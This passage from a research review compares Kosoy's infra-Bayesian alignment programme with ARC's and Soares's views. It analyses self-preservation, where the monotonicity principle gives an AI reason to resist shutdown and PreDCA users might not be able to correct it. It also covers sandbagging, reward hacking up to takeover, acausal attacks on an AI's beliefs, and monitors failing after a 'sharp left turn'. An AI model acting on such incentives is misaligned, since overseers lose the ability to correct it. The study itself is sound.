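A simplex is a triangle, a tetrahedron, or the equivalent in more dimensions. The third row matters most because the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes is a simplex. So the hard case includes problems where the outcome is one item from a list, which are surely more common than problems where the outcomes fill a ball.

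The cube shows why planning is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. A corner of the cube gives each of n people a value of 1 or −1, which assigns them to one of two groups. Given any list of pairs of people, Kosoy and Pathak construct a hypothesis under which the value of arm x is

−√(1 − γ² × Σ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²),

where the sum is over the listed pairs and γ is a small constant. Each pair that the grouping separates raises the value, so the best arm separates as many pairs as possible. Finding such a grouping is a classic NP-hard problem called MAX-CUT. If the hypothesis gave a precise linear reward for every arm, finding the best point in a cube would be easy, so the difficulty comes from planning for the worst case.

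Easy planning doesn't guarantee easy learning either. In another construction, each hypothesis corresponds to a group of k people out of n, and the best arm is to name that group. An adversary shows the learner the same network of acquaintances in every round. That network is consistent with every hypothesis whose k people all know each other, so a learner with low regret would have to find such a group, which is again NP-hard.

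These results limit what the programme can prove. The general 2024 framework has good regret bounds, but for some problems it covers, no efficient learner can achieve them unless standard assumptions about computation are false. An infra-Bayesian theory of practical agents will therefore need hypothesis classes with enough structure to make both planning and learning efficient. Balls with linear constraints are one such class, but they are unlikely to match the real world.

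However, NP-hardness concerns the worst instances of a problem. Finding the best weights for even a tiny neural network is NP-hard, yet gradient descent trains huge ones. A heuristic might likewise find good arms in most robust bandits that matter. This would help Kosoy less than an engineer, because she wants guarantees and a heuristic planner has none. Going back to agnostic learning wouldn't solve the problem, since it is also computationally intractable in many natural cases where ordinary learning is easy.

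### The first implementation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, most of them early-career researchers, describe what they believe is the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no lasting state.

The agent's belief is a set of a-measures, each a pair of a scaled distribution and a constant. These pairs keep a worst-case planner consistent when it updates. The set is usually infinite, but only its corners can affect a worst case, and updating never creates new corners, so the program can store just a short list of corners. Before each action, it calculates the worst case for each policy in a grid of possible policies and picks the policy with the best worst case.

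The first experiment checked the code. With only one a-measure, there is nothing to minimize over, so the infra-Bayesian agent should behave like an ordinary Bayesian agent. The two agents' results matched exactly in four two-armed bandits.

The second experiment used the two arms from the start of this section. Arm 1 gives a reward with probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks arm 2, which loses at most 0.3 per round relative to the better arm in the true environment, while always picking arm 1 can lose 0.5. But the Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have picked arm 2. The experiment therefore illustrates the theory but doesn't show an advantage over a sensible Bayesian.

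In the experiment on Newcomb's problem, the transparent box held $1 and the other held either $10 or nothing. With a predictor of accuracy α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of that threshold. However, the researchers gave it the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Any planner that knew how the prediction depends on its policy would make the same choices. The experiment also didn't need the Nirvana trick, which Kosoy and Appel's treatment depends on.

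The most informative test involves a trap. One arm pays $1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing $1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a definite probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent leaves this open. The table gives the median regret of the agents that always take the action with the best estimate:

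| Share of risky worlds | Infra-Bayesian | Bayesian with the correct prior | Bayesian with a badly wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | Not tested |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids disaster without anyone having to guess how common risky worlds are. But in safe worlds it keeps choosing the worse arm, so its regret is about a hundred times that of the correct Bayesian agent.

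The Bayesian agent with the badly wrong prior was easy to beat, because it gave risky worlds a probability of 1% when the true figure was 99%. The reported regrets imply that the trap goes off about once in 100 pulls, costing about $10 per pull on average. A Bayesian who knows which arm pays more should then avoid that arm once the probability of a risky world exceeds about 4%, since 0.7 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.3. A prior of 10% would have protected the agent nearly as well as worst-case reasoning did. Aryal and colleagues didn't compare their agent with existing robust reinforcement learning methods, which also plan for the worst case. The title's claim to outperform classical reinforcement learning is therefore much stronger than the evidence.

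### The distance to deep reinforcement learning

The theorems reach the second degree on the scale from the first section because they cover linear bandits and Markov decision processes, which are simplified versions of problems machine-learning researchers work on. The implementation reaches the third degree only if one accepts its baselines. None of the results so far are about trained neural networks.

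Deep reinforcement learning trains a network to act in environments with far too many states to list, such as video games or a computer desktop. Appel and Kosoy handle environments whose state carries over from one step to the next, but their bound grows with the number of states and their algorithm is too slow for large problems. Kosoy and Pathak have an efficient algorithm, but it only covers problems without such states, and someone has to supply the coordinates in which the constraints are linear. A deep network learns its own internal description of its inputs, and nobody has shown how it could use that description to learn a credal set, or find the worst case in one, with any guarantee. The agenda relies on a hoped-for mathematical theory of deep learning to close much of this gap.

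The theorems about sequences also assume the learner starts afresh after every episode, so they don't cover permanent traps. The trap in the 2026 experiment wasn't permanent either, since the agent lost $1,000 and kept playing.

A more modest step that seems feasible now is to compare Kosoy and Pathak's learner with standard linear bandit algorithms on problems where an adversary controls part of the outcome. This would be useful because they report no experiments, and a polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. The existing implementation doesn't test this because it uses a different algorithm, and its regret doesn't grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

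## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and the plan for an agent that learns its user's goals

In a robust bandit, the learner knows the reward for every outcome, but an AI in the real world wouldn't, because nobody can write down exactly what its user wants. Kosoy hopes the AI could learn this from the user. It would have to find the user in its model of the world and then infer the user's goals from their actions, and regret bounds don't help with either task.

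A standard reinforcement learner has difficulty even identifying its user, because a person appears in its hypotheses only as a pattern in the observations. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposed hypotheses that describe the whole universe from no particular viewpoint. The AI has to look for itself in that universe, and it can look for its user there too. Kosoy later used this idea as the basis for an alignment proposal that she first called PreDCA and then physicalist superimitation.

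### The trouble with starting from the agent's viewpoint

Kosoy and Appel use the term "Cartesian" for the textbook kind of agent, which stands outside its environment. The laws of physics are an incomplete hypothesis for such an agent because they don't describe its camera. The agent also needs bridge rules, which translate something like quantum fields into the brightness of each pixel. These rules are probably more complicated than the laws, and extra complexity can make learning very slow. For example, an agent guessing a password of n binary digits needs on the order of 2ⁿ attempts.

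A Cartesian agent also takes some absurd hypotheses seriously, such as that the laws of physics change whenever someone throws a towel over its camera. In the agent's own terms, this event is just "all the pixels are black", so the exception adds little complexity to the hypothesis. In physical terms, the exception would be extremely contrived, since nothing is special about one camera and one towel.

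A hostile superintelligent agent in a purely hypothetical universe, Mu, could in theory exploit this to influence our universe. Mu could simulate our AI's surroundings and arrange for the simulation to need only very simple bridge rules. An AI that prefers simple hypotheses would become almost certain that it lives in Mu's simulation. Mu could then make the simulation depart from our reality when that would lead the AI to do something irreversible in Mu's favour. Mu doesn't have to exist for this to work, as long as the AI can predict what such an agent would want.

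Kosoy and Appel call this an acausal attack. It exploits an ordinary weakness in learning. A learner that favours simplicity will rely on a false hypothesis that fits all the data so far and is simpler than the truth, whatever that hypothesis predicts next.

### Which programs does the universe run?

To find itself in a universe, an agent needs a way to tell which programs that universe runs. Suppose a program has an unknown output, either 0 or 1. Under some hypothesis, a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.3 if it is 0. If these probabilities were equal, we could learn nothing about the output from the lamp, so we would have no reason to think that anything had run the program. If they were 1 and 0, we could read the output from the lamp, so something must have run the program.

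The actual hypothesis is a mixture of these cases. With probability 0.6 the lamp shows the output, and with probability 0.4 something unrelated sets the lamp, turning it on three times out of four:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9,

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3.

Kosoy and Appel conclude that this universe runs the program with probability at least 0.6. They prove that for a single program with two possible outputs, the bound equals the total variation distance between the two physical distributions, which here is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

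The bridge transform extends this to any number of programs. Let y be a computational universe, which assigns an output to every program, and let x be a state of the physical universe. A hypothesis Θ is a set of joint distributions over y and x. (Formally, the set also includes scaled-down distributions, which are closely related to a-measures.) The bridge transform adds a third variable, α, the set of computational universes that the physical facts can't distinguish from y. In the lamp example, α = {1} means that the physical facts determine that the output is 1, so something ran the program. If α = {0, 1}, they don't determine the output.

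A distribution over y, α and x belongs to the bridge transform of Θ if y is always in α and the distribution passes the following test for every rule s that replaces one computational universe with another:

1. Replace y with s(y), but leave α and x alone.
2. Discard the cases in which s(y) is not in α.
3. Ignore α, and check that Θ allows what remains.

Suppose the output is 1, and someone claims that nothing ever runs the program, so α is always {0, 1}. If we replace the output with 0, we discard nothing, and the lamp is still on with probability 0.9. But when the output is 0, Θ allows the lamp to be on with probability at most 0.3, so the claim fails. The most probability we can assign to "not run" is 0.3 with the lamp on and 0.1 with the lamp off, for a total of 0.4, which matches the earlier calculation.

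The method depends on a hypothesis that leaves a program's output open, as a credal set (a set of probability distributions) can. If the hypothesis gave each output a definite probability, any change to the output would conflict with the hypothesis, and the bridge transform would imply that the universe runs practically every program.

An agent can now look for its own source code, a program that takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy gives the example of an agent checking whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent compares the case where its program responds to the input "red room" by lifting the left hand with the case where it lifts the right. If the physical universe would differ between the two cases, something in that universe runs the program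 on that input, so the hypothesis predicts a red room. This test replaces bridge rules. The agent can more or less ignore a universe that never runs its program.

Kosoy told Filan that the number of copies makes no difference. Two servers running the same AI in separate rooms might look like two copies, but it is hard to say whether one computer that does every calculation twice to catch errors also counts as two.

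The agent chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss, calculated on the assumption that its program follows that policy. But somebody might run the program with false memories. An agent that took responsibility for such copies could never trust its own memory, and so could never learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore require the program to follow the policy only on histories whose earlier stages the universe also ran. They call this definition tentative, with only one result to support it so far.

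### The monotonicity problem

A physicalist agent's goals also have to be about computations. Each hypothesis may describe physical states in its own terms, so a goal such as "more diamonds" can't refer to those states directly. Kosoy and Appel instead have the agent value computations that simulate the physics of diamonds. A simulated diamond is therefore worth as much to the agent as a real one, which Kosoy accepts.

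A stranger consequence is the monotonicity principle, under which a physicalist agent can never prefer that the universe run fewer computations. The bridge transform can establish that a universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't. A description in terms of tennis balls might be a rough summary of atoms, and the atoms might run programs that the first description missed. Kosoy and Appel want a finer description to reduce the agent's uncertainty and never add to it, so they always leave open the possibility that more programs are running. An agent that plans for the worst case gains nothing by wanting a program not to run, because in the worst case the program runs anyway.

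An agent that cares about one person's life illustrates the problem. It assigns a loss of 0 to a happy life and 10 to a miserable one. In Kosoy and Appel's construction, the agent's loss is the lowest loss of any history the universe runs, and the agent assumes the worst continuation for any history the universe doesn't finish.

| Lives that the universe runs | Loss |
|---|---|
| Happy only | 0 |
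| Miserable only | 10 |
| Both | 0 |
| Neither | 10 |

The agent can't prefer no life at all to a miserable one, or judge that adding a miserable life to a happy one makes things worse, though many people would say both. If it cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst outcome and extra copies of itself are never bad, so it has a reason to resist being shut down. If it cares about the world, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters, however much suffering that would end.

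Kosoy and Appel offer four replies, roughly from the most plausible to the least. First, humans may not be physicalists, in which case the theory has to be extended to cover Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe. Second, the formalism may be wrong, though with the simplest fix, finer descriptions would no longer reliably reduce uncertainty. Third, people who prefer death to suffering may be giving some weight to an afterlife, since nobody has experience of dying. Fourth, perhaps we should accept the principle. The appeal to an afterlife seems a strained explanation of why people want less suffering in places they will never visit.

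They also argue that the principle might do little harm in practice. The table shows that the agent still prefers a happy life to a miserable one, and it could likewise rank complete futures for humanity in any order. It would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and something worse, but by then something else would have failed badly. It could also go wrong by creating several disconnected worlds, some of them terrible. An AI that serves several people might have a motive to do this, for example to give Alice a world of her own, which might contain things Bob would consider atrocities. These situations may well be rare, but they include the ones where a mistake would do the most harm.

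About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy still called monotonicity the strongest objection to it and wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". A later note in the article gives a more optimistic view of ways to avoid monotonicity. In April 2025, Marcus Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*.

### PreDCA

By late 2022, Kosoy had turned the theory into a sketch of an alignment method. PreDCA stands for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". It needs a way to tell whether a program is an agent, and Kosoy and Appel's measure of intelligence provides a starting point. For a program G and a loss function L, the measure is

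g = −log₂(the probability that a random policy does at least as well as G, judged by L),

where the random choice favours simple policies. If one random policy in a thousand does as well, g is about 10 bits. A chess program should have a high g if L rewards winning at chess, and a low g for most other goals. One can therefore try to infer a program's goal by looking for the loss function that makes it look most intelligent. The search has to favour simple loss functions, because otherwise one could invent a function that rewards exactly what the program happens to do, and even a thermostat would look brilliant.

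With this definition, the AI goes through each hypothesis in its prior:

1. **Detection.** It looks for precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. A programmer who could have abandoned the project is one.
2. **Classification.** It sorts the precursors into benign (humans), irrelevant (animals and earlier AIs, for example) and malign. It would use their intelligence, their computing resources and perhaps a rough model of the human brain.
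3. **Filtering.** It discards every hypothesis with a malign precursor. If the AI lived in Mu's simulation, Mu could have chosen not to run it, so Mu would count as a precursor.
4. **Assistance.** It infers the goals of the remaining benign precursors and acts on some combination of them.

The definition of a precursor fails when a hypothesis implies with certainty that the programmer built the AI. Assuming that she didn't then contradicts the hypothesis, so the calculation has no meaningful result. Kosoy suggested also using vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave open what the programmer did.

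Many people who have ever lived might count as precursors, but the AI is supposed to help its user in particular. Kosoy proposed identifying the user as, roughly, the precursor with the closest two-way connection to the AI, where each affects the other. If the AI varied its actions at random, for instance, the person at the screen would see the changes almost immediately, while a stranger would notice them much later or never. The AI can't cheat by creating somebody who is easier to please, because an agent whose existence depends on the AI's choices doesn't count as a precursor. If the AI changed its user's mind, it would still have to follow the goals the user had before.

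Kosoy named three main worries about PreDCA. The definition of a precursor might have serious holes. She had no concrete plan for the classifier, which needs knowledge from outside computer science. And once the AI was confident that it had identified its users and their goals, it would defer to them only as far as those goals required. If the inferred goals were wrong, the users could not count on being able to correct the AI.

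She also thought the AI might not need the classifier, because of a conjecture similar to Robert Aumann's agreement theorem in game theory. If the AI and its user live in the same universe, each see much of what the other sees and start with compatible priors, they should converge on compatible beliefs. A simulation detailed enough to fool the AI indefinitely would have to contain a detailed simulation of the user, so the user should find the simulation hypothesis plausible too. The AI would then only come to believe hypotheses in which its user is still its user. But the conjecture may hold only if the two already have similar goals. The argument would then be circular, because the method is meant to give the AI the user's goals.

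One critic asked whether a hostile process could arise in the procedure that updates the AI's beliefs, where a filter on hypotheses wouldn't catch it. Kosoy replied that the AI would use a learning algorithm that provably, or at least conjecturally, converges to the right hypothesis. This answers the objection for the AI she has in mind but not for a deep network.

### Physicalist superimitation and later revisions

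Kosoy renamed PreDCA "physicalist superimitation" in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which still calls it a "hypothesized alignment protocol". In the comments, Marcus Ogren, who is married to Kosoy, calls it a promising plan but thinks it matters mainly as a proof of concept and expects better ideas to follow.

In the same discussion, one reader pointed out that the definition of an agent would give a low score to some strongly goal-directed programs. A program that explicitly searches for the best action can be very short, and the random choice of policies favours short programs, so such a program is not very unlikely to be drawn. Kosoy agreed and said she regarded this version of the measure as a toy model. A more realistic one would also account for how much computation a policy needs.

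*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also contained a conjecture about how far an agent's behaviour determines its utility function. A reader pointed out that if a Go-playing AI valued some position it never reaches at −1.01 instead of −1, its winning strategy wouldn't change, so nobody could tell the difference from its behaviour. Kosoy conceded that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested repairs. The ambiguity could matter for alignment, because an AI much more capable than its user might bring about situations that the user never had to choose between. Kosoy had earlier suspected that one could settle such ambiguities arbitrarily or by being cautious, but nobody has proved that this is safe.

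In her funding proposal *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy calls physicalist superimitation "one candidate approach". The proposal's main research topics are more basic: how learners can exploit the way complex regularities are built from simpler ones, how agents reason about their own thinking, and how several agents can learn about each other. Kosoy has since written about computational superimitation (COSI), which, judging by its name, descends from the earlier protocol. She hopes her group will eventually build a superintelligent AI based on COSI or a successor, after developing the theory much further and testing its assumptions on small models. She would support a global moratorium that also bound her own group, but without one she doesn't promise to wait for academic consensus.

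### What is proved so far

The theorems in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* are about the formalism itself. Kosoy and Appel prove that the bridge transform always exists for finite sets of programs and states, and that it behaves sensibly when a hypothesis becomes more detailed. They also show that if the world has a clean boundary between agent and environment, the physicalist calculation gives the same expected loss as the ordinary infra-Bayesian one. The two calculations can differ in problems like Newcomb's, because if Omega simulates a selfish agent to predict its choice, the agent cares about the simulation as another instance of itself.

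"Infra-Bayesian Physicalism" proves no regret bound, although Kosoy told Filan that a very simple one should be possible. Under that bound, an agent that could do a costless experiment to learn which universe it was in should do about as well as if it had known from the start. The paper also leaves open how to define a natural simplicity prior over physicalist hypotheses and how hard the bridge transform is to compute. The most important claims about the alignment protocol are all conjectures, namely that the AI would find the right user, infer the right goals and reject hostile hypotheses.

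Physicalist superimitation therefore has at most the first degree of connection with machine learning. Kosoy intended it to deal with hostile goals that emerge during learning, which is a problem about learned systems. But its theorems don't cover any learner that engineers use, and the robust bandit results don't apply to physicalist superimitation.

A natural next step would be to test the definition of an agent on small programs. One could write short programs, some with known goals and some with none, and check whether the measure distinguishes the two groups and recovers the goals. LessWrong's list of posts on infra-Bayesianism includes an August 2022 proposal to test the definition, but no post reporting results.

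## Should theory start from trained networks or from ideal agents?

Christiano and Kosoy both wanted a theory that would eventually apply to machine learning. Christiano started from the learning methods that engineers already used and asked how they could go wrong, so ARC's programme was about trained networks from the beginning. Kosoy started from a model of an ideal agent and set out to remove its unrealistic features. She designed her programme to connect with the mathematical theory of learning, and expected a separate theory of deep learning to link that theory to real networks.

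### Christiano's bet on familiar methods

In 2016, Christiano wrote an essay about what he called prosaic AI, a system that can do what humans do, built without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. It might combine a large neural network with simple additions such as memory and attention, and learn by reinforcement. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that people would build such a system, and that this case should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

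Christiano argued that researchers can gain only so much by waiting until they know what the system looks like. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends entirely on some unknown detail of the design, and the most likely version of that detail has a probability of 25%. If researchers assume that version now, they have one chance in four of doing useful work, so knowing the answer in advance would make them at most four times as productive. He expected most details to matter much less.

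Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that nobody could align such a system without a far deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that showing a problem has no solution means ruling out every possible approach, and nobody had come close to doing that. He added that if MIRI was right, researchers urgently needed to find strong evidence for it, because developers would then be unable to catch up on alignment later and would have to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records a related reason for his optimism, which is that many algorithmic problems turn out to be either solvable within a hundred years or provably impossible. ARC's worst-case method seems to suit someone who expects one of those two outcomes.

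In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano judges that the 2016 essay describes the AI of 2026 well but puts too much weight on inventing new methods. He now believes that scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work, with a little effort going to the most promising new methods, such as ARC's.

ARC is also prepared to abandon a method if it scales worse than training itself, Christiano writes. Suppose the compute needed to train a network grows with the square of its size, and the compute needed to explain it grows with the cube. For a network a thousand times larger, explanation would take a thousand times more compute relative to training, so a method that works in the laboratory would be useless for the largest models. MIRI's work on logical induction did not have to meet a scaling requirement of this kind.

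ARC wants to use theory to build a training objective that directly includes what the model would do in situations developers can't reproduce. An ordinary objective depends only on the model's behaviour on the training inputs. Developers can try to influence behaviour in new situations by adjusting the data or architecture, but they have to hope that good behaviour carries over. Christiano wants a method that would still work if training reliably produced models that do whatever earns reward.

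He gives the example of a chess program that sometimes decides not to play well. An estimator based on an explanation of the program would never report that the program isn't trying. But its estimate of the program's chance of winning a particular game would be lower if the program had decided to throw that game, because the explanation would cover the mechanism behind that decision.

### Kosoy's case for ideal agents

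Kosoy's starting point makes more sense if one thinks the field's main problem is vagueness. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo introduces Kosoy's work by noting that anyone can join a discussion about what it means for an AI to have goals, but that without precise terms the discussion becomes a clash of intuitions. AIXI, the uncomputable ideal agent described above, is at least precise, so researchers can list its faults and try to fix each one.

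The first fault that *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists in AIXI is that it ignores how much computation it would need. Limiting the running time of the programs it considers typically makes the agent computable, but still far too slow to run in practice. Efficient learners exist for environments with few states, but they assume that there are no traps, usually don't favor simple hypotheses, and can't represent anything as complicated as the real world. Kosoy is looking for hypotheses that are rich enough to describe the world and structured enough to learn efficiently.

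Simplicity alone doesn't provide that structure. For example, a terminal that rewards one 40-digit binary password takes only 40 bits to describe, apart from some fixed rules, and an agent that knows the password can enter it in 40 key presses. An agent that doesn't know it needs about 550 billion attempts on average. So there can be no general guarantee that learning time grows only modestly with the length of the environment's description and the time needed to get around in it. Theorists have to identify some further property that makes an environment learnable. The data on which neural networks succeed presumably have such a property, so identifying it could be a shared problem for the theory of ideal learners and the study of trained networks.

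A theory of ideal agents could apply to networks produced by gradient descent if intelligence has a simple mathematical core, and Kosoy argued in 2018 that it probably does. Her evidence is again that brains that evolved for prehistoric life can also design rockets. This would be an extraordinary coincidence if intelligence were a collection of unrelated tricks, each suited to one task, but trial and error has a reasonable chance of finding a simple general method.

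One commenter proposed a middle position, in which intelligence consists of many innovations that each help a little with a fairly broad range of tasks. The human body seems to be like this, since it has no simple core but many features useful for handling all sorts of objects. Kosoy found this plausible and replied that only a few of the innovations probably matter if we consider only the largest differences in performance, such as whether a task takes polynomial or exponential time.

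That reply concedes a lot. Algorithms that take n² and n⁴ steps both count as polynomial, but when n is 1,000 the second takes a million times as many steps. ARC's rule about scaling depends on this kind of difference. Kosoy's theory might correctly identify which problems a learner can solve in a reasonable time and still leave out most of what distinguishes one trained network from another.

Kosoy's approach brings some of MIRI's problems closer to learning. She told the AXRP podcast that MIRI first posed its questions about reflection in terms of logic and programs, but that infra-Bayesianism was the right language for them. For example, she imagines an agent with access to a computer that can run any program. The agent treats the computer as part of its environment and learns what programs do by running them. It can then handle uncertainty about mathematics as an ordinary learning problem,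 without the theorem-prover that logical induction relies on.

### The theory of deep learning that was supposed to arrive

Kosoy once wrote that a pretty good theory of deep learning would more likely than not exist within a decade. She thought the existing theory was far from complete but saw no sign that the problem was intractable. The decade isn't over, so nobody can say yet whether she was right.

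In 2026, a group of researchers argued that such a theory is emerging and proposed the name "learning mechanics" for it. They study how networks change during training and try to make testable numerical predictions about coarse quantities, such as the average error. Scaling laws, which relate that error to the size of the network and the amount of data, are the best-known regularities of this kind. *Quick Paper Review*, a response to their paper, finds these regularities encouraging but notes that theory has rarely predicted a new one. The theory's main practical use so far has been to provide rules for adjusting settings such as the learning rate as models grow. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* calls the theory impressive but sterile for the largest language models, and thinks a better one would give more weight to the data.

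Kosoy would need a regret bound that holds for a certain kind of network, trained in a certain way. A scaling law wouldn't be enough, because it predicts average error on more data of the same kind. It doesn't predict what the model will do in a new situation or show whether it has learned anything resembling a credal set. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* also says that other levels of description will always be necessary, just as people still need biology and psychology alongside physics. Learning mechanics could therefore achieve its own aims without providing the link Kosoy was counting on.

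The part of the theory that matters most for alignment still consists mostly of open questions. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asks in its research agenda which choices of optimiser and architecture most strongly push training towards helpful behaviour and which towards deceptive behaviour. Kosoy's recent work doesn't address this. As of April 2026, the latest items on her Alignment Forum page were about statistical learning theory, online learning and regret bounds. She has made progress on her part of the problem and appears to be relying on others for the rest.

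### Singular learning theory as a comparison

Singular learning theory also began as abstract mathematics, but it has gone further towards measurement than Kosoy's programme. It grew out of Sumio Watanabe's work on Bayesian statistics and starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's weights can compute the same function. The weights can therefore change in some directions with little or no effect on the training error.

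A single weight w, whose best value is 0, is enough to illustrate the main quantity. If the error is w², the values of w with an error below ε lie between −√ε and √ε, so making ε 10,000 times smaller makes this range 100 times smaller. If the error is w⁴, the range becomes only 10 times smaller. In general, the volume of weights with an error below ε shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^λ,

where λ is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. This λ is the learning coefficient. For large n, a Bayesian learner with n examples favours regions of weights for which

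n × training error + λ ln n

is small. If two solutions fit the data equally well, it prefers the one with the lower λ, which behaves like a simpler model.

Researchers can estimate λ for a trained network by sampling weights close to the trained ones and measuring how quickly the error rises. They have done this for small language models at successive points in training, using changes in λ to look for stages when new internal structure forms. The theorems about λ assume Bayesian learning, which gradient descent is not, so their guarantees don't apply to these measurements.

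Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, describes two intended uses of singular learning theory. One is to interpret a trained model by relating its internal structures to the data, and the other is to choose training data that will lead to the desired behaviour. He suggests that a deep understanding could eventually allow precise control over what a model can do. Participants in the discussion of *The paper that killed deep learning theory* disagree about how much the theory adds. One credits it with correcting older learning theory for using the wrong notion of generalisation and overlooking the flat directions. Another replies that these insights are much older and in general have nothing to do with singularities.

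Researchers could apply the theory to language models because λ is a property of one particular set of weights, so they could measure it long before anyone had a full theory of training. ARC can likewise check its estimates against sampling. Regret is harder to measure because one has to know the true hypothesis. The researcher knows it in an artificial bandit problem, but nobody knows it for a commercial language model. Being able to measure a quantity is only a start, though, since knowing a model's λ isn't enough to predict whether the model will lie.

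### Does work on current networks miss the hard part?

Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), argues that most alignment research avoids the central difficulty. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities start to carry over to many new domains but its good behaviour does not. He compares this to human history, in which people gained a huge share of their present abilities from culture and textbooks, far too quickly for evolution to correct what they did with them.

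He applies this to eliciting latent knowledge in an invented dialogue, and warns that he may be misrepresenting the people involved. He argues that the AI may gain its most dangerous abilities by some route other than gradient descent, so developers may not be able to train the bad behaviour away easily or quickly. He also argues that the reporter may suddenly become unable to read the AI's concepts. He compares this to scientists scanning mammal brains throughout their evolution, who have decoded the visual cortex and are making good progress until one species invents language and starts thinking about topology. If the reporter is capable enough to keep up, the developers have a second powerful system whose honesty they need to ensure.

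Christiano replied that this was too vague to guide research. He wrote that ARC ordinarily writes down specific ways an AI might generalise far beyond its training and checks whether a proposed solution would generalise too. The AI might have a causal model that stays accurate in new conditions, reason through longer chains of deduction, or keep learning by trial and error after release. He didn't think any of these ruined the approach. For gradient descent, the task is to start with a good reporter, let one small step change the network, and find a good reporter for the changed network. He asked for a description of what the AI would be computing when this failed, and didn't think Soares had given one.

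Another commenter objected that Christiano was assuming away what might be the hardest part, finding a concrete statement of the problem. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant only that one can discuss examples. He compared ARC to a cryptographer who finds that an attacker can intercept messages by impersonating each party to the other. Fixing that flaw won't make communication secure against every attack, but it is a sensible way to make progress.

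I think Christiano is right about method. ARC can't test a proposal against Soares's objection, whereas the counterexamples in its work on eliciting latent knowledge defeated many proposals that had looked promising. But Soares's first problem remains. ARC currently plans to build an explanation alongside training, and if a model later acquires knowledge by doing its own research and keeping notes, the explanation somehow has to cover that too. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* asked whether the plan extends to AIs that learn continuously. That case is on a list of things to consider, but the question hasn't been answered.

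Christiano and Soares also expect AI to develop differently. Christiano wrote in 2026 that nothing conceptually surprising needs to change between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get reward and one that would try to take over a government. On this view, today's networks already show the problem in a weaker form. Soares thinks that the decisive change is still to come and that researchers can learn little about it by studying present systems. Taylor and colleagues partly shared this worry even in MIRI's machine-learning agenda, where they rejected any solution that depends on a system failing to discover some fact.

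ARC's plan has since moved closer to what Soares asked for. He wrote that he would count interpretability research as a real attempt to solve the problem if it aimed to understand an AI well enough to reshape its goals after the sharp left turn. A training objective based on a full mechanistic explanation is about that ambitious, although Soares would probably doubt that anyone can find such an explanation in time.

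Soares was more favorable to Kosoy, naming her and Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, among the few people who had identified poorly understood aspects of cognition that bear on the hard problem. But he expected this kind of research, at the pace of the previous decade, to take a century to produce enough understanding to align a mind. He thought early breakthroughs might speed it up, or fifty people might succeed where three to six had not.

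Kosoy disagrees with parts of both positions. She is more hopeful than MIRI's founders. She has written that she can see what a theory of rational agents will look like and a concrete way to build it, whereas Yudkowsky seems to think such a theory is far off. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she also rejects Soares's claim that adding researchers to an existing alignment programme does little good, because hers has many problems that people can work on in parallel. She wouldn't rely on experiments with current networks alone, but she thinks theory and experiment together can be extremely powerful, even if the theory can't produce numerical predictions by itself.

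### What would settle the question

Kosoy judges a theory by whether it is rich, fits with other bodies of knowledge, explains things and is useful in practice. Infra-Bayesianism does reasonably well on the first two, given its links to bandit theory and economics. One could test whether it explains anything about trained networks by training ordinary deep reinforcement learners on robust bandit problems, some from the class that Kosoy and Pathak proved tractable and some from the classes they proved NP-hard. If the networks did well on the tractable problems and badly on typical cases of the NP-hard ones, that would be evidence that a theory of ideal learners describes real ones. If they did equally well on both, the theory's main distinction, between tractable and hard problems, would be in the wrong place for practical purposes.

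For ARC, the deciding evidence would be whether the computation needed to explain networks grows faster than the computation needed to train them, as researchers train larger networks on the same task. ARC can't make this comparison yet, and explaining a single AlgZoo network would still leave the rate of growth unknown.

Soares's claim is the hardest to test. One could fit a reporter or an estimator to a model during training, then leave that tool unchanged while the model improves by other means, such as longer reasoning or stored notes. If the tool's accuracy collapsed as the model's abilities grew, Soares's case would be much stronger. If the tool kept working, he could reply that the sharp left turn hadn't happened yet. He has said he doesn't expect much more warning than researchers already have, so a good result would reassure Christiano more than it would persuade Soares.

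## Does every behaviour of a network have an explanation that training can afford?

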